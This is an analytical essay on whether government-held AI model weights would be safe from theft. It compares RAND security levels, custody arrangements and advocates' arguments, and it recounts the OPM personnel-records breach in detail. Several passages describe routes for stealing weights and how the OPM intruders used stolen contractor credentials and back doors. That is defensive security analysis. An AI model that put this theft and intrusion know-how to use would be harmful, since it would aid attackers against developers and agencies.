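# US government security breaches as evidence on whether government-held AI weights would be safe

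## Model weights, theft and what government custody means

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at predicting text, writing code or whatever else its developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and use the abilities its developer paid for. Foreign intelligence services and commercial rivals therefore have reason to steal the weights of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. People who work on US AI policy disagree about who should guard these weights.

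Some want the federal government to hold the weights because it has decades of practice at keeping secrets from other states. Others reply that it has often failed, and can point to the theft of federal personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the Shadow Brokers' release of National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tools, the "Vault 7" leak of CIA hacking tools, Edward Snowden's disclosure of NSA documents, and Jack Teixeira's posting of classified papers on the chat service Discord. The intelligence cases count most against government custody, because one would expect the NSA and the CIA to be good at protecting secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, lists American intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. How much these cases show about the safety of weights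 depends on what a thief of weights would take and on what "government custody" means, since people use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

### What a thief would take

The size of the file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly store a parameter in two bytes, or in one with a small loss of quality, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up one to two terabytes. Frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, but RAND cites an estimate that puts the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in the terabytes.

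RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection and about 185 days over a link that hardware caps at one megabit per second. This difference explains the interest in physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. But two terabytes also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a network cap doesn't stop an employee who can reach the storage itself.

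A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which RAND reports was $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer's safeguards offer little protection after that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

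Nobody can recall stolen model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time, and the copy runs on the thief's machines without contacting the developer. A company can close a customer's account or change a leaked password, but it cannot disable a file on someone else's computer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that companies also lose control of weights they publish on purpose. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

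A stolen model goes out of date, and estimates differ on how much time a theft would save. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, puts China's AI sector only seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so one stolen model would save it months. Months could still matter a great deal if models begin to do AI research themselves, since the holder could use the stolen model to build the next one.

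Securing the weights, whoever holds them, would not stop a company's research know-how from leaking. That know-how is in source code, documents and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of it can leak in one brief conversation.

### Five levels of protection

Most discussion of weight security uses RAND's scale of security levels (SLs). RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each level is defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

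| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
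| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

RAND's scale doesn't cover insiders, meaning people who take or leak what their employer trusted them with, until SL3. A company at SL2 can have competent defences against outside hackers and still have no real defence against a disgruntled engineer. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system would seriously hinder a top state operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

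*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft by engineers and security strategists, tries to turn SL5 into a working specification. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The companies' current level of security is harder to establish. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk from May of that year, guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were far lower. This was her own estimate, and she told the audience that nobody states these levels publicly. She co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, which gives her unusual contact with the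 companies' security staff but also a reason to stress the gap. The guess is now well over a year old. Even allowing generously for progress since then, it suggests that no company is yet a "hardened developer", meaning an AI company whose defences can withstand state attackers.

RAND wrote the scale for AI companies, so it doesn't directly grade federal agencies. But protection equivalent to the government's rules for Top Secret intelligence is only one item on the SL5 list, which also includes the eight layers, the isolated network and much else. By RAND's standard, an agency that handled weights exactly as it handles its most sensitive documents would still fall short of SL5.

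### How the government guards secrets

Those rules start with classification, which ranks information by the harm its disclosure could do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential if release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Material about intelligence sources and methods is also labeled Sensitive Compartmented Information, and staff may handle it only in specially built rooms.

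A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Only the government can grant clearances, but employees of private contractors can hold them. Applicants normally have to be US citizens.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance must also have a work reason to see each classified item, and whoever holds the item is supposed to check that they do. AI companies also have to decide who needs access to their weights, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how few people that should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

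An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less protected networks, so people carry data in and out on physical media. This makes remote attacks much harder but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, probably reached its target on a USB stick, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to steal weights. An air-gapped classified network can also connect many sites and thousands of cleared people, so protecting data inside it depends heavily on need-to-know rules, which limit each person to the information their job requires.

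Thiergart and colleagues adapt much of this for private companies: an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves" that run only approved code, and five tiers of staff vetting modelled on clearances. They call the vetting scheme the best feasible private approximation of the government's, but leave open whether it would be good enough without government help. Copying the government's system outright would cause other problems. Thiergart argued in her talk that clearances take too long for the AI industry, that a very high share of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that strict compartments would slow research prohibitively. Government custody under these rules could therefore shut out many of the people who know the models best.

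### The forms that custody can take

In the most drastic version of government custody, an agency holds the only copy of the weights. The developer hands them over, deletes its own copies, and can then use the model only on the government's terms, if at all. This version is the closest to "nationalising" a model and the only one that removes the developer as a target for theft.

An agency can instead hold a second copy while the developer keeps and sells the original. This lets the government run the model on its own secrets, but it also creates another place from which the weights could be stolen. RAND warns that weights can be lost through a less secure copy even when the system is secure in every other respect.

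A contractor can also run the model for an agency on a classified network. Contracts may then differ on who holds the usable copy of the weights, who has the encryption keys and whose staff administer the machines. If the contractor acts for the agency and has a usable copy, this counts as government custody even if no federal employee ever handles the weights.

A fourth arrangement leaves the weights with the developer and adds government protection. IAPS proposes that the NSA offer voluntary threat detection to developers and to the data centres that house frontier weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named researcher on the RAND report, calls for a national push to reach RAND's top security level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national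 security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government would hold no copy of the weights under these proposals, so they don't amount to custody, but they address many of the same worries and compete with custody for support.

Ordinary government use of AI falls outside all four. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that federal agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August 2026 through a version of ChatGPT that had passed the federal security review for cloud products. Staff send questions and get answers back, and the agencies never receive the weights.

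### Custody that already exists

The clearest existing case is at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and to move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, Microsoft would help with deployment, and OpenAI researchers with clearances would review how the laboratories used the model.

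The move was complete by August. A second announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, then among OpenAI's strongest, and described work on plutonium ageing and biological threats. Neither announcement uses the word "weights", but a model can hardly run on a classified machine unless its weights are there too, so a usable copy of o3 has probably been at Los Alamos since 2025.

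Venado combines two of the forms above. A private company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency in charge of the weapons stockpile. Triad therefore holds the copy for the government, while OpenAI kept the original and continued to sell access to it. The stakes were also lower than for an unreleased model, since OpenAI's paying customers could already use o3, and by the time of Kelley's report the company had moved on to GPT-5.6.

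The Pentagon's arrangements are larger and less clear-cut. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (March 2026) describes OpenAI's terms for classified work. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety systems, and cleared OpenAI engineers stay involved. The military uses the model on a classified network while OpenAI retains considerable control, so the deal falls somewhere between a contractor-run copy and a plain service.

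Two months later the Pentagon signed agreements with more companies to deploy their AI systems on classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists seven, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle as the eighth. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for computing environments that handle Secret data and above.

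The missing name was Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and moving its classified work to other suppliers. About 90 percent of that work had moved by September 2026, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system from the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier, and its users were trying newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake and said having several was his top priority. If those models run inside classified environments, each one is another set of weights to guard there, and after each change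 of supplier someone has to delete the old set from every machine that held it.

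## Three views on handing weights to the government

Some people see those extra sets of weights inside classified environments as a safeguard, while others see them as a liability. Most writers argue about custody of the weights as part of a larger proposal, a national programme that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as well as guard it. Supporters often call it a "Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a programme.

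A national programme would hold the weights of the models it trained, so these writers' views on theft also apply to government custody. They also worry about who would control the technology, but that has little to do with theft. Someone can oppose a national programme because of who would control it and still think it would guard weights well.

### Custody raises the risk

Opponents of government custody point to files that agencies had strong reasons to protect but still lost. Their strongest examples are the stolen NSA and CIA hacking tools, which resemble weights because they are digital and anyone who copies them can use them. They argue that if decades of practice didn't protect these tools, it won't protect something new and more valuable. This conclusion depends on agencies guarding weights about as well as they guarded the files they lost. An agency could instead build much stricter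 protections for a handful of models, and supporters of custody expect that it would.

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, cites past government security breaches as evidence on whether government-held weights would be safe, though he doesn't conclude that the government should stay out. He worked on security at the AI company Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. He says the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone for the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the designs. The attackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others. Ladish also cites the theft of personnel records and hacks of the NSA and the FBI.

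The F-35 theft supports a second premise, that secrets spread once the government owns them. An agency would take custody of a model partly to use it, and other agencies would then want it too. Venado already serves researchers from three laboratories. The engineers and administrators who run the machines pose more danger than people who send the model questions, and so does any other site that gets its own copy.

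The third premise is that custody would change how hard foreign states try to steal the weights. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how merging American AGI development into one project could convince China that Washington regards AGI as decisive, and so provoke larger attacks. The attacks might also come earlier, before the project had its defences in place. Custody without a merger could have a similar effect if an agency kept several companies' weights at one site, since a single successful operation might yield all of them.

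Forethought also argues that one very large project could have a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can try to get in, than several small ones. The attack surface grows partly with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems, and partly with their total size, because every employee and building is a possible way in.

A reader of the note objected that this was the wrong comparison. If total resources stayed fixed, merging three companies should shrink the attack surface, because defenders would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Forethought replied that resources wouldn't stay fixed. Three companies with 100 employees each might become a central project with 1,000, because the government would be spending heavily to beat China. Each argument is right under its own assumption about resources, but the made-up numbers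 can't show which assumption is more likely to hold. The same reader doubted that earlier attacks would do much harm, since the thieves would get weaker models. Forethought agreed that the models would be weaker, but wasn't confident that strong defences would be ready before the models became dangerous.

Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have more money and access to the government's best security, but it calls the net effect on theft unclear. It expects stronger defences to shut out many weaker thieves but to help less against China, which has both the skill to keep trying and the strongest motive. Forethought tentatively opposes a single project because it fears concentrated power, so it offers an argument for this view without fully holding it.

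Clearance rules that exclude foreign staff strengthen this case. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and he doubts that a Manhattan Project for AI could employ them. His own objection concerns the loss of talent and dynamism, not the risk of theft.

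### Custody lowers the risk

Supporters of government custody base their case on how powerful the attacker would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version in June 2024, in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects that once China's leaders grasp what AGI would mean, they will put billions of dollars and thousands of people into stealing it, and might even send special forces. He argues that security that keeps out today's criminals and industrial spies would be far too weak to stop such an effort.

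Aschenbrenner doesn't think companies will build stronger security on their own. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security falls behind rivals that refuse it, even though the country would gain if every company accepted it. Harris and Harris, writing for the firm Gladstone AI, reach a similar conclusion from interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI company staff and people who had run hacking campaigns for states. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected only a light penalty for bad security, though he stressed that this was a guess.

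Harris and Harris go further, saying that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier companies. Their evidence is mostly statements from unnamed insiders, plus known Chinese operations, several of which hit cloud and broadband providers. This evidence makes theft at the AI companies plausible but doesn't establish it for each one. Harris and Harris also say that most of the companies have improved their security somewhat since 2024, but not enough.

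The next premise is that some defences are available only to the state. Aschenbrenner lists the authority to vet employees intensively and to threaten leakers with prison, as well as the NSA's knowledge of how other states attack. Ladish, who wants a partnership rather than a handover, explains why companies struggle to match some of these defences. Hiring laws limit how they can screen applicants, and network security does little good if intruders can walk into a data centre and take the drives, so the site also needs armed guards.

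Harris and Harris add a counterintelligence argument. They want the national project to disrupt rival programmes abroad and to use what American spies learn there. They also point out that the constitution keeps American agencies from spying on American companies, while Chinese agencies have no such limit, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more than the US government about a US company's latest model. Government custody of the weights would correct this, but so would a law requiring companies to report their progress to the government.

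Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably take AGI weights from private companies if that were its top priority, even after a crash programme to protect them. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft down to single digits would require "more or less, a government project". This is one person's judgement, and Aschenbrenner doesn't say how the expert reached it. Even this expert assumed that some risk would remain, so the dispute is about how much government custody would reduce it.

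The project Aschenbrenner describes would have stricter security than the places where agencies have lost secrets. He wants air-gapped data centres guarded like the most secure military bases, researchers working in the special rooms used for intelligence material, and several people's approval before any code runs. The NSA or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defences. Harris and Harris think such a site has to be built from scratch, because nobody can add this security to an existing data centre.

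Aschenbrenner, who supports government custody, grants that the government's security record isn't perfect. He lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files among the things foreign states have managed, as proof of how strong the attackers are. On that reading, the theft is a reason to bring in the state's full resources. This is the best reply supporters of custody have to the government's record, but the government ran the system that failed, so the theft is also evidence of weak defense.

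An agency can also learn from a failure. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's disclosures, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could pose real threats. The NSA began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks, and it monitored staff for unusual behaviour. Her account of these changes includes no measure of whether they worked.

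Supporters of government custody concede that companies can do a lot to protect their secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks private firms could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they tried, and he admires trading firms that keep their edge even though someone could give it away in an hour's conversation. He first says that adequate security needs "government help", but soon afterwards reports the expert's view that it needs something close to a government project. A company that kept its own weights and accepted NSA testing and armed guards would meet the weaker condition, so much of his argument is compatible with companies keeping the weights.

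More damagingly, Harris and Harris concede that the national project would have to buy its equipment from much the same suppliers as the companies do, and that China makes many key data centre components. Building with existing parts could put Chinese backdoors inside the country's most sensitive site, and moving the supply chains to America would take years. They think this danger can be reduced, but only with hard trade-offs. They also accept that gaps in staff and computer security at the companies could compromise a national project, which would presumably have to recruit many of the same people.

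Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved, and that period has now ended. IAPS's 2026 estimate that China is only seven to eight months behind is consistent with his forecast. But Chinese companies also do strong research themselves and learn from whatever American companies publish, so the gap can't show how much China has stolen.

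Political support for custody may grow whatever the merits of these arguments. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to ask whether someone could steal models from private data centres, and to be unhappy if the answer is a probability. He accepts that the risks are real but fears the response will put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies. He would divide control among those agencies, civilian departments, Congress and outside bodies. An intelligence official could object that each additional body with access to the weights is another place to guard. Leicht's plan could avoid this problem by dividing decisions about the model while keeping the weights in one place.

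### The arrangement decides

Ladish rejects the choice between company and government because he thinks each would fail alone. He thinks commercial incentives are strong enough to get companies to SL3 on RAND's scale, and some perhaps to SL4. He guesses that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority state operations, might take about a third of an AI company's budget, which few would spend if their competitors did not.

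The government can test a company's defences with better attackers than the company could easily hire. Ladish thinks that states employ the best attackers, and a defender needs attackers to find out whether its defences work. Companies normally hire testers to try to break in, but the best of these are well below the level of a top state service, and they aren't allowed to plant spies on the staff or tamper with a supplier's software, so a company that passes such a test still doesn't know whether it could stop a state.

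But Ladish calls handing the whole problem to the government "a recipe for disaster". He cites its record of breaches, its bureaucracy and the limits on what it can pay. He thinks most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, and that AI companies understand their own systems better than any agency would. He also expects AI to become an important defensive tool, and doubts that the government has the expertise to use it well. This part of the talk dates from February 2024, before the Pentagon's classified deals with AI companies, so the government may have gained some of that expertise since.

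Ladish admits that he has no clear plan for the partnership he wants. He suggests that the government might secure the computing sites while companies do the research, and he doesn't rule out partial nationalisation. He also sees a strong security argument for having fewer projects, because companies' security would vary even under a common standard and attackers could target the weakest. In the discussion of Forethought's note, one of its writers was more hopeful, and thought the government could probably bring between two and five projects up to SL4, and maybe SL5. On this view, each project only needs to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure.

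In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail what government supervision could look like. They studied seven existing sets of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They found that such rules work less well if the body in charge, the requirements, the checks on compliance or the means of enforcement are weak. From this they derived three possible regimes for AI companies and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

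| Approach | What companies would face | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces | A new law covering every developer of high-risk models, with inspections, government break-in tests and power to suspend operations | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Security conditions for companies that want to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Moderate |
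| Certification run by industry | Voluntary membership, with outside audits and public loss of certification | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with cooperation | Shared intelligence, optional government testing and help with staff vetting | Low | None imposed |

The ratings are the team's own judgements of how the four approaches compare with one another. None of the four puts the weights in government custody, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that enforced standards would protect weights better than an agency would. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach for every case. They say the stricter ones make sense if policymakers believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but warn that heavy requirements might hold back innovation and shut out small firms.

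Enforced standards would also answer Aschenbrenner's point about competition. If the law makes every American developer accept the same 10 percent slowdown, none loses ground to a domestic rival. Government custody is therefore only one way to solve the problem he describes. Standards are a weaker answer to his argument about what only the state can do, because an inspector can tell a company to stop insiders but can't give it the powers of a counterintelligence service. For that reason, several advocates of leaving weights with companies also want the government to share its intelligence and vetting.

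Feldman and colleagues also belong in this camp, since they want the federal government to take responsibility for the companies' security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat dangerous models as the United States treats nuclear materials and pathogens. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff already work in contractors' factories. The framework concerns dangerous behaviour by models at least as much as theft, but the same examiners could check for both.

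Current policy is closer to the loosest of RAND's four approaches. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June asks developers to let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Compliance is voluntary, and examining a model doesn't require a copy of its weights.

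Supervising AI companies would put sensitive security information in federal hands. Under the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe, companies would file security plans, incident reports and quarterly risk reports with a new federal institute, and government testers would find out where the companies' defences fail. Together, these records would show a thief where to attack each company. Anyone who distrusts the government with weights because of its record of breaches therefore has some reason to worry about this information too. The danger is smaller, since a company can fix a weakness after a report on it leaks but can't recall stolen weights.

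### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about six points, which people sometimes confuse with one another when they argue.

Ladish thinks that advanced states can compromise almost any target but have to choose, because each operation is expensive. If he is right, government custody makes theft by outsiders less likely when it raises the cost of an attack by more than it raises the value of the weights to the attacker. Forethought leaves open which would rise more. Aschenbrenner argues that a state willing to spend whatever it takes would attack companies just as hard. The record of federal networks is relevant, but the clearance files were on an unclassified network, and nobody proposes to keep frontier weights on one.

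The leaks of NSA and CIA hacking tools are the closest precedent critics of government custody have. Supporters can reply that hacking tools have to leave the agency to be useful, since an operator runs them against someone else's computer, while a model can be used without moving its weights. This reply depends on strict limits on copying the weights, so it would fail for an agency that wanted the model on ships, at overseas bases or at a dozen contractors.

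Supporters of custody mention vetting more than any other advantage, but it is also where the precedents look worst, since Snowden and Teixeira both held clearances. The controls that Neuberger described to AI Frontiers limit what anyone can do alone, in case a vetted person betrays the agency. A company can adopt such controls without the government, and RAND expects an insider-threat programme from SL3 upward. The threat of prison doesn't require custody either, as Aschenbrenner himself mentions the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI code from Google. The state's remaining advantage is the depth of its background investigations, but AI Frontiers reports that these can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China. Harris and Harris see Chinese nationals in the companies as a serious insider risk, while Ball sees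 foreign researchers as talent that a national project would lose. Both could be right about different people, whom a rule based on nationality would treat alike.

It is also unclear how secure the developers are. Ladish put most of them between SL2 and SL3 in early 2024, close to Thiergart's guess a year later. Both were informed estimates by people outside the companies. Harris and Harris are much more pessimistic. Even with an exact grade for every company, comparing them with an agency would require grading the agency on the same scale. Critics of government custody tend to compare the government's actual record with a company that has fixed its faults, while supporters tend to compare actual companies with a highly secure government facility that nobody has built.

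People also disagree about what known breaches prove. Ladish thinks most attacks by states go undetected, because most names on leaked NSA target lists never appear in public reports of hacking. If so, a company with no known theft may not have noticed one, and a count of public breaches would reflect which attackers got caught or wanted publicity more than which victims lost most. This selection effect could favour either side. Federal failures may be better known because leakers published the material and Congress held hearings, but some of the worst thefts from agencies may still be secret.

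The risk also depends on whether government custody moves the weights or adds a copy. The case for lower risk is strongest when one isolated site holds the only copy, and the case for higher risk is strongest when agencies get copies while the developer keeps selling the model. Los Alamos and probably some of the Pentagon's deals are of the second type, which leaves the developer's copy exposed. Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's security levels, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Removing that exposure would mean taking the model away from ordinary customers or protecting the whole commercial service to the same standard. Aschenbrenner accepts the second option and wants the data centres that answer users' questions to have the same intense security as those that train the model.

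## Outside hackers in federal networks: the personnel-records breach and later intrusions

The 22 million clearance files that Aschenbrenner cites came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps staff records for the federal government and at that time also ran most of its background investigations. The public record of this theft is unusually full because a House of Representatives committee spent a year investigating it, and OPM's inspector general, an internal watchdog with independent auditors, had been criticising the agency's computer security since 2007.

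### How the hackers got in and stayed

Malware that investigators found in 2015 showed that hackers had been in OPM's network since July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). OPM kept few logs (records of who connected to what, and when), which a committee staffer quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) compared to security-camera footage. As a result, nobody can reconstruct what the hackers did for about 17 months after July 2012.

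OPM learned of the breach on 20 March 2014, when the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told it that data was leaving its network. Someone outside the government had noticed it. OPM and US-CERT decided to watch the intruder to learn their aims before forcing them out. During those weeks the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, took manuals and documents describing the systems that held the background investigations. A member of the response team later told the committee that these would help an attacker because they explained how the systems fitted together and might list account and machine names.

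Krebs on Security (2016), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, gives the committee's account of what followed. On 7 May 2014 a second hacker, X2, logged in with the OPM credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. X2 installed malware and a back door (a hidden way to return). OPM didn't notice. It was still watching X1, who had begun loading keystroke-recording software onto the computers of several database administrators. OPM thought this brought X1 too close to the clearance files, and on 27 May it carried out a plan called the "Big Bang" to expel X1. This removed X1, but X2, who had been inside for twenty days, remained.

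In June X2 reached the servers used for background investigations and probably OPM's mainframe. The hackers began taking the files on 3 July, according to an official chronology described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). In October they moved from OPM's network into an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records.

| When the data left | What the hackers took | How many people |
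|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | Manuals and system documents | Full extent unknown |
| July and August 2014 | Background investigation files | 21.5 million |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | 4.2 million current and former employees |
| March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million of the 21.5 million |

OPM found X2 on 15 April 2015, when a traffic-decryption tool installed the previous December turned up odd connections to opmsecurity.org. The site was registered to Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. US-CERT fed the details into Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system, and within about a week had found signs of the December theft too. Einstein looks for known malware, so it had missed these hackers for most of a year.

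The background files recorded applicants' debts, drug use and mental health treatment. They also exposed spies. The CIA did its own background checks on recruits, so a supposed diplomat with no OPM file was probably a CIA officer. Krebs cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency withdrew officers from Beijing for this reason. Like stolen weights, the files can't be recalled, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden saying that the data will stay useful to China until the people in it are too old to matter.

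The theft also damaged the vetting system, which supporters of government custody consider one of the state's main advantages. The stolen files reveal the vulnerabilities of millions of people with clearances, which would help whoever holds them recruit insiders. An intelligence official asked Krebs whether the hackers could also have altered records and given clearances to their own recruits. Krebs had heard no good answer, though he offers no evidence that this happened.

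### The safeguards that OPM lacked

X2 got in with a stolen password, and nobody has publicly explained how the hackers obtained it. The password alone wouldn't have been enough if OPM had required two-factor authentication, which asks for something more, such as a smart card. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, had told them to adopt smart cards on all systems by the start of fiscal year 2012, but OPM didn't adopt two-factor authentication for remote logins until early 2015. The committee concluded that this step would have ended X2's access. Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the May 2014 login, but it may have done much less against someone who already had a back door, since the hackers took the fingerprints in late March 2015, about when OPM made the change.

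Reports conflict on how widely OPM required smart cards for login. Nextgov reports from the committee's findings that 99 percent of users needed only a password. Michael Esser, the agency's assistant inspector general for audits, told the committee that by September 2014 more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a smart card, but none of its 47 major applications did (Esser, 2015, *Statement of Michael R. Esser*). The first figure counts users and the second counts workstations, which may explain some of the gap. On either figure, someone with a contractor's password could get far into OPM's systems.

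Esser's office reported serious weaknesses in OPM's security management in 2007 and expanded the finding in 2009. Each part of the agency looked after its own systems, often through staff who had no security training and another full-time job. OPM began to centralise this work in 2012, and the auditors thought it was helping. But the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found 11 of the 47 major systems running without a valid authorisation, the security review that every federal system must pass before it operates. Two of the 11 hosted most of the agency's other systems, two more belonged to the office that ran background investigations, and one belonged partly to the inspector general's own office.

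The auditors also found that OPM had no accurate list of its servers and databases, and that its main monitoring tool received data from only 80 percent of major systems. They recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems. OPM replied that it would keep authorisations current and avoid interruptions to its work, and it shut down none of the systems. Esser thought a core reason for the lapses was that officials faced no consequences when their systems' authorisations expired.

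The audit appeared on 12 November 2014, after hackers had stolen the background files but a month before they took the personnel records. Following its recommendations might not have protected those records, since the hackers took them from the Interior Department's data centre. The earlier warnings are stronger evidence against OPM. Two-factor login was a known requirement, and the agency missed the deadline for it by more than three years.

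Low spending was part of the problem. OPM spent about $7 million a year on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2015, according to the committee's tables, or roughly 33 cents a year for each person in the background files. The Small Business Administration, which holds nothing as useful to a foreign spy, spent $10 million on cybersecurity in 2015.

### Who got the blame

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, concluded that the theft was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored their inspector general, underfunded security, and misled the public and Congress. In July 2014, for example, while X2 was copying the background files, OPM said that nobody's personal information had been taken in the breach it knew about. OPM didn't know about X2 at the time, so its statement looks more like ignorance than deceit.

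Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to endorse the report. He argued that it understated contractors' role, since the hackers had used a contractor's credentials, and that federal security rules for contractors were inadequate. His explanation is compatible with the report's, because OPM decided what a contractor's credentials could access. His point about contractors matters for weights because a contractor may well hold the government's copy, as one does at Los Alamos.

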